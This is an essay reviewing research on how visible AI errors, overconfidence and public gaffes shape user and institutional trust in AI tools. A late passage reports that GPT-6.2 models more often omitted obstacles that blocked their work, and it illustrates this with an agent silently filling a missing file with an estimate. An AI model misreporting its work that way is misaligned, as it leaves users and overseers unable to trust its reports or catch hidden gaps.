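*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens to trust after a run of errors. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw an invented question, a simulated system's answer and the system's confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was correct, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned the result.

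Normally the system was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was higher when it was right. One group saw only this behaviour. Another saw ten normal rounds, then five wrong answers given with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 normal rounds. After the five wrong answers, people in the second group bet about 5 cents per round, compared with about 7 cents in the first group.

The difference lasted into the final 20 rounds, when people who had seen the five confident errors bet 5.3 cents on average, against 6.8 cents in the first group. By then, those who had seen the errors were almost as good at judging whether the system was right, at 90% correct against 92%. From the nineteenth round on, they earned $1.58, about a quarter less than the $2.07 earned by people who never saw the errors.

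Some caution was sensible because participants couldn't know whether the bad run would return. It was harder to justify after 25 or more normal rounds, when someone who was right nine times out of ten would have gained by betting more. But the experiment had no human adviser, so it doesn't show that people would have forgiven a person sooner.

A single confident error lowered bets by an estimated 0.5 cents, which was not statistically significant, compared with 1.4 cents for five errors. Seven or nine errors reduced bets no further, although earnings kept falling. In Prahl and Van Swol's study, by contrast, one bad recommendation drove many people away. The results likely differ because the question-answering system was already wrong in three rounds out of ten, so one more mistake was not very surprising. An error probably reduces trust most when people expected the system to be right.

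The timing of errors may matter as well as their number. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people a classifier that labelled 14 images for either military security or social media moderation. The classifier made either no false alarms or one, which was severe or mild and came at the start, at the end or at a random point. Although every classifier that erred had the same accuracy, the timing and severity of the error affected how much people trusted it. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could raise trust by arranging for a demonstration to end well.

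Freel and colleagues review earlier robot studies that disagree about which errors are worst. In one, failures at the end of a task did the most damage, while in another, severe errors at the beginning did. Freel and colleagues measured trust straight after the last image, when a late error was still fresh in people's minds. To learn whether a late error's extra effect lasts, someone would have to ask the same people again a week later.

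Apologies have a mixed record of restoring trust. *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (Wadley, 2023) describes a study in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises to do better all failed to fully repair people's trust in a robot after three mistakes. Researchers at TU Dortmund simulated a failure by a conversational AI system in an experiment with 261 people. Explanations of the system's output restored stated trust about as much as human-like responses, such as an apology, but people who received explanations were significantly more likely to keep using the system.

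The Dortmund result is another case in which trust and reliance did not change together. Unlike an apology, an explanation can tell users which tasks to avoid, which may be why it kept them using the system. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, also found that their 162 participants generally preferred apologies from chatbots that explained the error. When the error involved bias, they sometimes preferred an apology that expressed empathy. However, preferring an apology is only weak evidence that it would restore trust.

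It isn't clear that an apology should restore trust in a language model. When a colleague apologises, we expect them to try not to repeat the mistake, but a chatbot can produce a fluent apology or explanation whether or not anything about the system has changed. The chatbot that John Scalzi corrected about "strawberry" soon repeated its mistake. Repeating the test gives much better evidence of whether the system has changed.

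Some interventions reduce people's aversion to algorithms. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combines 89 results from 32 experiments and finds that such interventions have a small overall effect of 0.23. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested one of them in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), which was to let people slightly adjust an algorithm's output.

### Experts and current AI systems

Most of this evidence comes from students and paid online participants, who have no professional reputation to protect. But Logg and colleagues also tested 70 people who worked in national security, mostly for the US government. They estimated a person's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. Like the other participants, they received advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people.

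The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm. Their forecasts were about as accurate as the volunteers' when the advice came from people, but less accurate when it came from an algorithm, because the volunteers took more of the algorithm's advice. The sample was small, and one piece of advice was badly wrong, putting a 12% chance on an event that happened. Still, the result suggests that an expert may ignore a useful system without having seen it fail. An official who cites a viral error as the reason for rejecting a tool might have rejected it anyway.

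The tools in the older experiments also differed from current AI systems. Dietvorst and colleagues used a fixed formula for one kind of forecast, and the researchers knew it was better than the people they compared it with. A language model does many kinds of work, some better than people and some worse. Avoiding it after an error counts as algorithm aversion only if it does that particular job better than the human alternative, and a buyer may not have measured whether it does.

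Participants in those studies thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They were right when the model was a fixed formula. A chatbot generally won't learn permanently from one user's correction either, but its developer may replace its underlying model within months. In the betting game, by contrast, participants were always judging the same system.

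Feedback is perhaps the biggest difference. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants the true answer after every practice forecast, so participants saw all the model's errors. The researchers expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. In expert work, many errors stay hidden for a long time, while almost anyone can spot a trivial one. If trust falls only after errors that people can see, it will depend heavily on trivial failures, even when serious ones are more common.

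## When do trivial failures, or their absence, lead to too much trust?

If people lose trust mainly after errors they can see, they may trust a system too much when its errors are hard to spot. Developers can unintentionally add to the problem by fixing the failures that people joke about while others remain. People may also overtrust a system that succeeds at a hard task if they assume it will succeed at easier ones.

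### Morgan and the black box

In the mathematics experiment described earlier, people raised their expectations of ChatGPT much more after it solved a hard problem than after an easy one. This is human projection, and it could lead a firm to give an AI work that people do better. To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux let participants watch an AI attempt many problems and then decide how to use it.

Participants saw 60 mathematics problems one at a time and gave each to either a randomly chosen person or the AI. Half the problems were "blue" and half were "green". People got the blue problems right 78% of the time and the green ones 23%, while the AI's success rate was 66% on each colour. After each choice, participants learned whether their pick had succeeded and earned 3 cents if it had. Finally, they chose who would solve ten more problems of each colour and could earn up to $2.

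The best final choice was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI, for an average of 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving everything to the AI would average 13.2, and giving everything to people 10.1.

One group worked with "Morgan", an AI with a humanlike logo, whose sample answers appeared on the screen as if someone were typing them. The other group worked with the same AI, presented as a "black box" without any human reference. Of the 59 people who had Morgan, 34% gave it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the 58 who had the black box (p = 0.016). With the black box, 73% made the best choice, compared with 55% with Morgan (p = 0.046).

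Dreyfuss and Raux expected all-or-nothing decisions because of how their model represents learning. A manager who projects fully believes that the AI has a single level of ability and that the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for it. The manager sees results only for the tasks the AI does. A choice is stable if the belief that best explains those results also makes the choice look right.

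The experiment's success rates show how this works. Suppose the manager uses a standard formula from exam scoring,

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

with average human ability set at 0. The manager first gives the AI only the hard problems, and it gets 66% right. By the formula, that is an ability of about 1.9, which implies a 96% success rate on the easy problems. People manage only 78% on those, so the manager hands them over as well.

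The AI then gets only 66% of the easy problems right. No single ability level would produce 66% on both easy and hard problems, so the manager compromises on an estimate of about 0.9, which implies 90% on easy problems and 42% on hard ones. Both figures are above the human rates, so the manager keeps using the AI for both kinds of problem, even though it does worse than people on the easy ones. The manager blames the disappointing results on bad luck.

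If the manager had started with the easy problems, they would have stopped using the same AI for everything. It solves 66% of those problems, compared with 78% for humans, so the manager would infer that its ability is low and expect it to solve only 14% of the hard ones. Once the AI was no longer used, there would be no new results to correct the mistake. In this model, using the AI for only one kind of task never lasts, even when it is the best policy.

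Undertrust can turn into overtrust without any change in how the manager thinks. Dreyfuss and Raux show that, in an extension of their model where the AI improves over time, a firm that projects fully adopts the AI too late and then uses it too widely.

The experiment supports a milder version of this theory. Even with Morgan, most participants chose the split that the theory rules out for someone who projects fully, so most people can't be projecting fully. An earlier sample of 309 people also showed less full adoption with the black box, but the best choice was no more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants misjudged which colour was harder for people, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the second sample. The evidence for better decisions therefore comes only from the second sample, and depends on 117 people and a p-value just under 0.05.

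The black box also lowered participants' initial expectations of the AI, which by itself could discourage full adoption. But the difference in full adoption remained when the researchers adjusted for those expectations. People who thought Morgan was good at one kind of problem also tended to think it was good at the other. With the black box, the two beliefs were unrelated by the end, as one would expect if people had stopped projecting.

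Participants also lost an average of only 1.2 correct answers out of 20, or about 12 cents, by giving everything to the AI. They therefore had little reason to study the results closely. Refusing to use the AI would have lost them 4.3 answers. People might be more careful with more at stake, though professionals make similar mistakes. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its competence.

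### A better model that does worse

Outside experiments, few people watch an AI attempt 60 problems and learn each result. Most try a few questions and guess how it would do on others. Vafa and colleagues call this inference the human generalization function, and collected 18,972 examples of it across 79 tasks from two standard AI tests. In each example, someone estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

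For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A right answer about a television sitcom, for instance, had no obvious bearing on arithmetic. The researchers therefore used BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and sampled more of those. As a result, the collection shows what people generalise from but overstates how often they do.

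These guesses matter because they determine what people use a model for:

accuracy in use = sum over questions of (share of use × 1 if right, 0 if wrong)

An ordinary benchmark fixes the share of each kind of question in advance. In practice, people choose what to ask after seeing what a model can do, so a model that does at least as well as another on every question can still have a higher error rate in use if they ask it harder questions.

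Vafa and colleagues use two hypothetical models to illustrate how success on some tasks can lead to too much trust. The weaker model can do only arithmetic. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. The user sees the weaker model fail at calculus, gives it only the arithmetic questions, and gets 100 right answers. The stronger model does well at arithmetic and multivariable calculus, so the user trusts it with all 300 questions and gets 200 right and 100 wrong, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 67%.

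The stronger model also produced 100 more right answers, so the user is worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. A student checking homework may still prefer the stronger model, but a nurse calculating doses should not.

The researchers built this difference in costs into a comparison of eight real models, from Alpaca, which is small, to GPT-4. For each question, *b* is a person's estimated belief that the model will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers:

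score = *b* if the model is right, α(1 − *b*) if it is wrong

Vafa and colleagues then averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. A user with weight α should use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold, 0.569, and still led at 90%. At 99%, it came last with 0.379, while Alpaca came first with 0.392. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious.

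This ranking is weak evidence for that conclusion, partly because the gap between first and last place is only 0.013. At such a high weight, the score also measures almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, and the rescaling removes nearly all the credit for getting fewer questions wrong. A cautious hospital would not be safer using Alpaca. The scores imply that people's average confidence in the wrong answers was a little over 60% for all eight models. GPT-4 was much more capable than the others, but people were no better at anticipating where it would fail.

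Even that figure comes from BERT's estimates of what people would believe after seeing a single answer from a model they couldn't identify. Real users see more answers and know the product's reputation, which could make their beliefs more or less accurate.

Llama-2 70B, an open model, answered a question about how households divide extra income between spending and saving, then got a basic sum wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a football match but failed on a nearly identical problem. In both cases, people who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second right. That was understandable in the football case, since almost any person who solved one problem would solve the other.

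Later work supports the general point more than the ranking. Dreyfuss and Raux also found that people's predictions were inaccurate in mathematics, and they suggest why people generalise between some subjects and not others. People see ability in mathematics as related to ability in physics but not in literature, which is a sensible way to judge a person. Kelly and colleagues found a weak link between newer models' results on close variants of a question, so one right answer is also little evidence that a model will get the next variant right.

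A short trial can also mislead by luck alone. A tool that gets one question in five wrong has a 33% chance of answering five in a row correctly (0.8⁵).

### When the strawberry question stops failing

A model can learn the answer to a famous question without overcoming the weakness behind it, so a buyer who tries the strawberry question on a new product may be falsely reassured. The idea that such fixes make buyers trust products too much is a conjecture, supported only by indirect evidence.

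Some of that evidence points the other way, suggesting that right answers to trivial questions do little to raise trust. Vafa and colleagues used BERT to predict how people would react to 10,000 random pairs of questions. The average chance that people would change their minds was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one pair, BERT predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would hardly change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer would change it more.

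A famous question differs from other easy questions because people know that AI systems have failed it. Someone who hasn't heard about those failures will think that counting letters is easy and ignore a right answer. But people who follow AI news know that the task has been hard for language models, so they may count a right answer as success on a hard task, the kind that raises expectations most. If so, false reassurance mainly affects people who know something about AI but whose knowledge is a year or two out of date.

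Suppose that, before the question became famous, 80% of good products and 20% of poor ones answered it correctly. A right answer then multiplied the odds that a product was good by 4, so a buyer who was 50% confident that it was good should have become 80% confident. Now suppose developers have since fixed their products' answers to the question, so that 99% of good products and 97% of poor ones get it right. The same answer should raise the buyer's confidence from 50% to only 50.5%. A buyer who still uses the old figures will be 80% confident in nearly every product on the market, including the poor ones.

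Fixing a famous failure also changes which errors people see. Imagine a tool that makes ten errors in every 100 tasks, four of them absurd and six that only a specialist would notice. If the developer removes the absurd ones, the error rate falls from 10% to 6%, but to a user who isn't a specialist it appears to fall from 4% to zero. People in the jacket experiment similarly overrated a classifier when all its mistakes were on sentences they couldn't judge.

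It is less clear whether seeing a tool pass the famous test of counting the letters in "strawberry" makes a buyer trust it more with other work. Researchers could test this directly by showing three groups the same mix of good and bad contract summaries from the tool. One group would also watch the tool answer the "strawberry" question correctly, the second would watch it pass an equally easy question that never became a joke, and the third would see only the summaries. If the first group trusted the tool more than the second did, that would show that the question's fame was responsible.

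### Errors that nobody laughs at

Automation complacency, which is checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right, has been studied for much longer. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for people's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. They also described automation bias, a related problem in which people overlook something because a decision aid didn't flag it, or follow the aid's advice when it is wrong.

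In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. People missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. When watching the gauges was their only job, they caught most of the failures. They missed failures more because of where they decided to look, probably unconsciously, than because of a fixed belief in the machine.

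This suggests that a silly error may sometimes help users by reminding them to check the AI's other work. A lawyer who sees a chatbot miscount letters may then read its case summary more carefully. If the silly errors stop, the lawyer loses that reminder, whether or not the summaries have improved. This is an extrapolation, since the failures in the flight simulator weren't absurd and happened in the task that people were supposed to be monitoring.

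Checking less is often the right response to a reliable system. Suppose it takes five minutes to check a summary, a check catches any error, and a missed error leads to ten hours of extra work. Each check then saves an average of 12 minutes if the error rate is 2% (0.02 × 600), but only 3 minutes if it is 0.5%, which is less than the check takes. The break-even rate is about 0.8%. A reader who stops checking after 50 good summaries is complacent only if the true error rate is above the break-even rate. But 50 good summaries can't establish that it is below, because a tool with a 2% error rate will produce 50 in a row without an error 36% of the time.

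People also defer to machines that have no record of success. UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a university news article, describes two experiments in which people controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw eight photographs marked as ally or enemy, each for less than a second, then identified one of the targets from memory and decided whether to fire. A robot gave a random opinion, but participants knew only that it might be wrong. When it disagreed with them, they changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time, and their final choices about 50%, no better than chance.

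The robot's mistakes were never absurd. "I think this image had an ally symbol" was a reasonable thing to say about a photograph that had flashed past, and participants never learned whether it was true. Some of the effect may arise because people often defer to a second opinion, from a person or a robot, when they are unsure of their memory. But the fall in accuracy shows how much harm plausible advice can do when people can't check it.

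People may also think that a machine is surer of its answers than a person is. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments. In the first, 113 people watched an agent choose which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. They believed the agent was another participant in some rounds and a robot in others, but the researchers generated both sets of choices in the same way. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46. This 8-point gap was nearly as large as the 10-point gap between their ratings for correct choices (55) and wrong ones (45).

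The gap also appeared when the researchers called the machine a "computer algorithm" and when the task was to say which of two countries had the larger population. It was not statistically significant when the task was to recognise emotions in faces, where people may not expect a machine to do well. In another experiment, participants could change their answers after receiving advice, and accepted the algorithm's advice more often than a person's.

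Colombatto and Fleming's last experiment shows that a system's past record can influence how people read its later answers. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, and learned after each choice whether it was right. The researchers then made both algorithms about 65% accurate and stopped giving feedback. Participants still thought the formerly better algorithm was more confident. Without feedback, it was reasonable for them to rely on what they had seen before. Many users of AI tools are in the same position, because a product that impressed them last year may have changed or may now be doing different work, and nobody tells them whether its answers are right.

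These agents only made choices, while a chatbot also writes sentences, which carry their own signs of confidence. Speed may also matter, since people in the first experiment thought faster choices were more confident, especially when the robot made them. A person who answers at once is often sure, but a chatbot's speed depends partly on the length of its answer and how busy the company's computers are. Participants in that experiment also rated the robot as more trustworthy than the person, though seeing an answer as confident is different from trusting it.

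Asking a model how well it did may not correct a user's excessive trust in it. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and four language models estimated their own performance on trivia, predictions of American football games and Academy Awards, and a picture-guessing game. Both groups were overconfident beforehand and had similar success rates. When the researchers asked again afterwards, only the people seemed able to adjust their estimates. Newer models may be better at this, but users who rely on a model's report of its own work still have to check whether it is accurate.

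OpenAI has found a recent example of inaccurate reports by its own models. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. They also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety report on the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers the problem on a page titled "Blocker Deception".

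Suppose an analyst asks an agent to compare this year's spending with last year's, but last year's file is missing. If the agent reports this, the analyst spends a minute finding the file. If the agent fills the gap with an estimate and doesn't mention it, the analyst receives a finished table that looks like every other table the agent has produced. The table has no absurd error to screenshot, and rereading it won't reveal the problem. The analyst would have to check which files the agent opened, whether or not "deception" is the right word for what the agent did.

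GPT-6.2 Astra also did best of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested on viral-style questions. A buyer who chose it for its resistance to embarrassing mistakes could therefore have ended up with a model more likely than its predecessor to leave out a blocked step. An increase in two tests doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work, and OpenAI reports that instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. But people who use the same models without those instructions can't assume the same improvement, and they may not be able to tell from the finished work whether a step was left out.

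## Do public gaffes sway the people who decide for institutions?

Most participants in the experiments on trust were students or paid volunteers who judged a tool for themselves. An official who approves a chatbot for a benefits office decides for thousands of other people, has advisers, and may have to defend the choice in public. A gaffe could affect that decision by changing what the official believes about the tool, or by making the official worry about being blamed for approving it. Psychologists and legal scholars described most of the steps in this process long before chatbots existed, in work on famous names, toxic waste and nuclear accidents. But recent surveys of executives fit this account poorly, because executives report a lot of trust in the kind of AI that people joke about most.

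### From a screenshot to a decision

Officials rarely have figures on how often chatbots go wrong, but they may well remember the advice to put glue on pizza. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. In one study, people at Stanford University listened to a recording of 39 names. Some heard the names of 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, while others heard those of 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people asked whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners were asked to write down every name they could remember, and they recalled about 12 of the 19 famous names and 8 of the 20 less famous ones.

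In another study, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people judged first place more common for most of the letters. Words that begin with R are much easier to think of than words with R in third place, such as "strawberry". Paying people for accuracy made no difference in a version of this study, so an official who badly wants the right answer may make the same mistake.

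These results are limited evidence about judgments of AI. The two groups of names were almost equal in size, so a small bias was enough to change the judgment. The results don't show that anyone would mistake an error that occurs once in 100,000 answers for one that occurs once in ten. Memorable successes should also have the same effect as memorable failures. An official who has just read that AI solved a famous mathematical problem can easily recall it, and may then expect too much of a chatbot that calculates housing benefit.

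Repetition could strengthen the effect. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe how a belief can spread because people keep expressing it, a process they call an availability cascade. People who know little about the subject adopt the belief because others seem to hold it, while those with doubts keep quiet or agree in public to protect their reputations. Each repetition makes the claim easier to recall and harder to question.

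Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where residents feared chemicals from an old waste dump. They imagine a resident who at first thinks the press is overreacting. She meets fewer and fewer neighbours who agree with her, and eventually wonders what she has missed. In their view, the fear persisted for decades after scientific findings that should have ended it.

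The chair of a purchasing committee could easily mistake one widely seen screenshot for several independent tests. Suppose five members each say they have heard that a tool is unreliable. If each had tested it separately and got a bad result, and a bad result was twice as likely from an unreliable tool as from a reliable one, the combined likelihood ratio would be 2⁵, or 32. If all five had seen the same screenshot, the committee would have one piece of evidence, with a likelihood ratio of at most 2.

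The pressure to keep quiet can also protect a bad tool. A committee member may not want to defend software that told people to eat rocks, but in a company whose chief executive champions AI, voicing doubts is riskier. In a KPMG survey for the second quarter of 2026, 67% of respondents agreed that their chief executive actively owns AI as a strategic priority. Kuran and Sunstein note that the same process can exaggerate small dangers and hide serious ones.

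At Love Canal, one of Kuran and Sunstein's examples, people feared for their health and demanded that the government act, whereas hardly anyone is frightened by a chatbot miscounting letters. Kuran and Sunstein also describe "availability entrepreneurs", activists and others who publicise selected incidents to start a cascade, and who often do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem. A viral chatbot error may spread without any such campaign, simply because people find it funny and websites want the traffic.

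The jokes do sometimes reach business readers as advice. Sarkar quotes an article in *Inc.*, a magazine for business owners, whose writer couldn't get ChatGPT to count the Rs in "strawberry" correctly. The article recommends having a person check everything an AI produces before acting on it, which is sensible regardless of the joke. It then suggests not firing "Steve from accounts" yet, because "Steve can count the R's in strawberry". This judges AI's fitness for an accounting job by a trivial task, although one light-hearted article doesn't show that any employer reasoned the same way.

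A single event can also matter to someone who knows it is rare. Slovic (1987) argues in *Perception of Risk* that people read some accidents as signals of what else may go wrong. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people think they understand trains. When a small accident happens in a new and poorly understood system, people suspect that the operators don't understand it either. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation and much greater opposition to nuclear power.

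AI may well provoke this reaction. An official might accept that the glue answer was one among millions and still conclude that Google had launched a product without finding out what it would do. That judgment about the company's testing could well be fair. A low error rate might not reassure this official much, because the worry is about errors that nobody has thought to count. A description of how the company tests its products would be more relevant.

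### Blame for visible errors

Even an official who judges a tool's reliability with perfect accuracy might reject a good one out of self-interest. Suppose the staff of a housing office answer 10,000 questions a year and get 500 wrong, while a chatbot would get 300 wrong. Buying the chatbot would spare about 200 people a wrong answer, but they would not know to thank the official. One absurd answer among the 300 could end up in a newspaper beside the official's name. If the official turns the chatbot down, the staff's 500 errors continue and attract no attention.

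In that case the gaffe changes how much the official relies on the chatbot, but not how much they trust it. A rule that protects people who followed a sound procedure might help, as might a requirement to publish the staff's error rate next to the chatbot's. Better information about accuracy would not help, because the official already has it.

Senior people expect to answer for AI that goes wrong. In 2026, ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and governance, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields. Asked who would bear ultimate responsibility if an AI system caused harm, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer and 13% the chief information security officer. Another 20% didn't know. In KPMG's survey, 32% said the chief executive or executive committee was accountable for business decisions made or informed by AI, and 34%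 said another named top executive was.

Both questions concern AI that an organisation already uses, and neither covers responsibility for benefits lost by rejecting a useful tool, so the surveys can't show that officials get more blame for visible errors than for missed benefits. The claim is plausible mainly because a newspaper can interview the victim of a chatbot's mistake, while nobody can identify the people a rejected chatbot would have helped. It has some support from Tariq and colleagues, who found that people judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly where humans normally decide, but their participants were judging the mistake, not the manager who had bought the algorithm.

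Fear of blame can also push managers to adopt AI. A manager whose chief executive has promised investors savings from AI may get into more trouble for adopting it slowly than for buying a mediocre product. Public embarrassment does not always lead institutions to withdraw a system either. New York City left a chatbot for business owners online after journalists exposed its wrong legal advice.

### Questions that people ask to get a wrong answer

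Sarkar argues that many of the famous answers aren't failures, because people often ask the questions behind them to get something funny to share. A corrected answer would disappoint someone who wants the joke. Sarkar therefore calls the wrong answer superficially incorrect but "discursively" correct, meaning it serves the conversation the person wanted to have.

On this account, people who share the screenshot also have to imagine a naive user who would follow the advice. Everyone in the conversation knows the question was a joke, but the screenshot seems to matter only if someone might have asked it seriously. Sarkar suggests that people partly see themselves in this imagined user, and that laughing at the answer is a way of distancing themselves from that user.

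Sarkar advises researchers to stop using these answers as examples of incorrect AI behaviour. The essay describes a workshop talk, supposedly about responsible AI, that was little more than a series of such screenshots with commentary. Such examples take up time that could have gone to genuine harms, and they make those harms look frivolous when the two appear together. Researchers also have more rigorous ways to find failures, such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

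Officials rely on experts to tell them which AI problems are serious, so a screenshot of an AI mistake is likely to carry more weight in an expert's presentation than in a news feed. Sarkar points out that people can use jokes about these mistakes to dismiss real concerns, as in "How can AI take your job? It can't even spell strawberry!" An official who accepts that argument may not prepare for AI that can do the job.

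One objection is that some users do ask in earnest. People got the glue answer when they searched for how to make cheese stick to pizza, an ordinary question. Sarkar concedes that people who lack the shared background may be misled, especially when the absurdity is subtle, and leaves those cases to later work. One of the essay's own examples, from *The New York Times*, is about health searches, where people want a serious answer. Many people could tell a reputable medical site from a candy company on a standard results page, but a single block of text that combines several sources may confuse them.

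A person's motive for asking also makes no difference to what the system produces. AI Overviews received the same words from a joker as from an anxious parent, and had no other way to tell them apart, so a question asked as a joke can still reveal a real fault. Sarkar is right that a talk on errors in cancer diagnosis doesn't need the rock-eating answer, and that a pile of screenshots mostly shows how many people enjoyed the joke. But the advice goes too far if it rules out using the glue answer in research on how AI summarises forum posts, because that answer is a clear example of the problem.

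### What executives report about their own trust

A 2025 survey suggests that public gaffes don't strongly influence executives. Nearly all the famous errors came from chatbots and AI-written search summaries, yet generative AI was the kind of AI that respondents trusted most. The market research firm IDC conducted the survey with support from SAS, a company that sells data and AI software. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Rising, but Trust Gap Limits Impact* (2025) reports that the 2,375 respondents included business and IT leaders in banking, insurance, life sciences, government and education. According to SAS's announcement of the results, 48% reported "complete trust" in generative AI, 33% in agentic AI and 18% in traditional AI, the older kind that includes most machine learning.

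Few if any AI products deserve complete trust, so many of these answers probably reflect enthusiasm more than considered judgment. People may also have used traditional AI long enough to know its faults. A single survey can't rule out that trust in generative AI would have been even higher without the jokes, but if gaffes did lower it, something else raised it by much more.

SAS commissioned another survey in 2026, which covered 2,700 "decision-makers" in 28 countries, according to Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (September 2026). About three-quarters said they trust generative AI and 66% said they trust agentic AI, while nearly 90% said that agents play some part in decisions at their organisation. Semafor doesn't give the wording of the questions. These figures don't show that trust rose from the year before, because the earlier 48% was for "complete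 trust", which is a much higher bar than trust.

An agent can act before anyone has checked its work, which gives executives an ordinary reason to trust agents less than chatbots. Gaffes don't explain the gap well, because the best-known ones came from systems that only answered questions. The reasons people gave for overriding an AI's decision are more informative. Semafor reports that the most common was that the AI hadn't sufficiently explained how it reached its answer, which respondents cited more than twice as often as wrong output.

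That counts against the idea that obvious errors are the main thing putting managers off. But the question was about overriding a particular decision, and a manager's reasons for doing that might differ from their reasons for turning down a product. Managers may also cite missing explanations because they can't recognise errors in specialist work without seeing the reasoning.

Workiva, which sells financial reporting software, surveyed 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives, about AI mistakes inside companies. Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (August 2026) reports that 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* describes the question more narrowly, as about AI output in an annual report,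 with 45% very confident and 39% somewhat confident. In the same survey, 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that had reached board members or people outside the company.

Those two figures add up to 110%, so at least 10% of the executives gave both answers. That means at least 38% of those who reported such an error (10 in every 26) were still confident in unreviewed output, and the true share is probably higher. An error in an executive's own company ought to matter more than a stranger's screenshot, yet many executives evidently stayed confident after one.

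These errors, however, were probably not funny. It took an internal audit to find them, which suggests they were plausible enough for readers to miss. The result fits the idea that people keep trusting a system whose errors are hard to see, but it doesn't show how the same executives would have reacted to something absurd in their annual report. The seriousness of the errors is also unclear. Companies with good auditors will find more errors than companies with poor ones, so the 26% partly reflects how thoroughly companies checked.

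Junko Swain, Workiva's chief accounting officer, told Accounting Today that executives may be confident about AI in general but less confident about their own organisation. Only 11% thought their data was good enough for AI. If Swain is right, this is nearly the opposite of the gaffe account's prediction that executives would think poorly of AI in general because of what they see online, and better of the tools they know.

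Worry about AI mistakes doesn't necessarily reduce spending on AI. Tech.co's *A Quarter of IT Leaders Say AI Mistakes Have Impacted Their Business* describes a survey of 1,250 IT decision-makers and 1,250 other employees, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026 by the business software company GoTo and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. About a quarter of the IT decision-makers reported AI mistakes that had harmed their business, and 91% worried that one could. Yet about nine in ten respondents thought their company should maintain or increase its spending on AI.

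By the same arithmetic, if nine in ten of the IT decision-makers held that view, at least 15% of them had both experienced a harmful mistake and wanted to keep spending, or at least three in five of those who had experienced one. They may have had good reason, since a tool can make a costly mistake and still save more than it costs. "Maintain or increase" also groups people who want to spend more with people who just don't want to cut.

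ISACA's poll measured how organisations govern AI, not whether they think it is accurate. Nine in ten respondents said employees at their organisation use AI, 38% said the organisation has a formal AI policy, and 22% said the financial return had met or exceeded expectations. Only 36% said that people approve most AI actions before they happen, and 56% didn't know how quickly they could shut down an AI system in a security incident. Organisations that were very afraid of a humiliating error would presumably have found this out, but some respondents may not be the people who would shut the system down.

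All these sponsors have something to sell. Workiva's product helps companies trace and check their figures, SAS sells AI software, KPMG sells advice, and ISACA announced its results alongside new courses and credentials in AI auditing, security and risk. Accounting Today lists three similar surveys, by the audit firm Schellman and the software companies OneStream and Parseur. In Schellman's, 74% of AI governance professionals believed they could pass an AI compliance audit today, while 65% reported AI incidents or near misses in the previous two years. The agreement between these surveys counts for less because each sponsor chose its own questions and benefits from finding that its customers are confident and mistaken.

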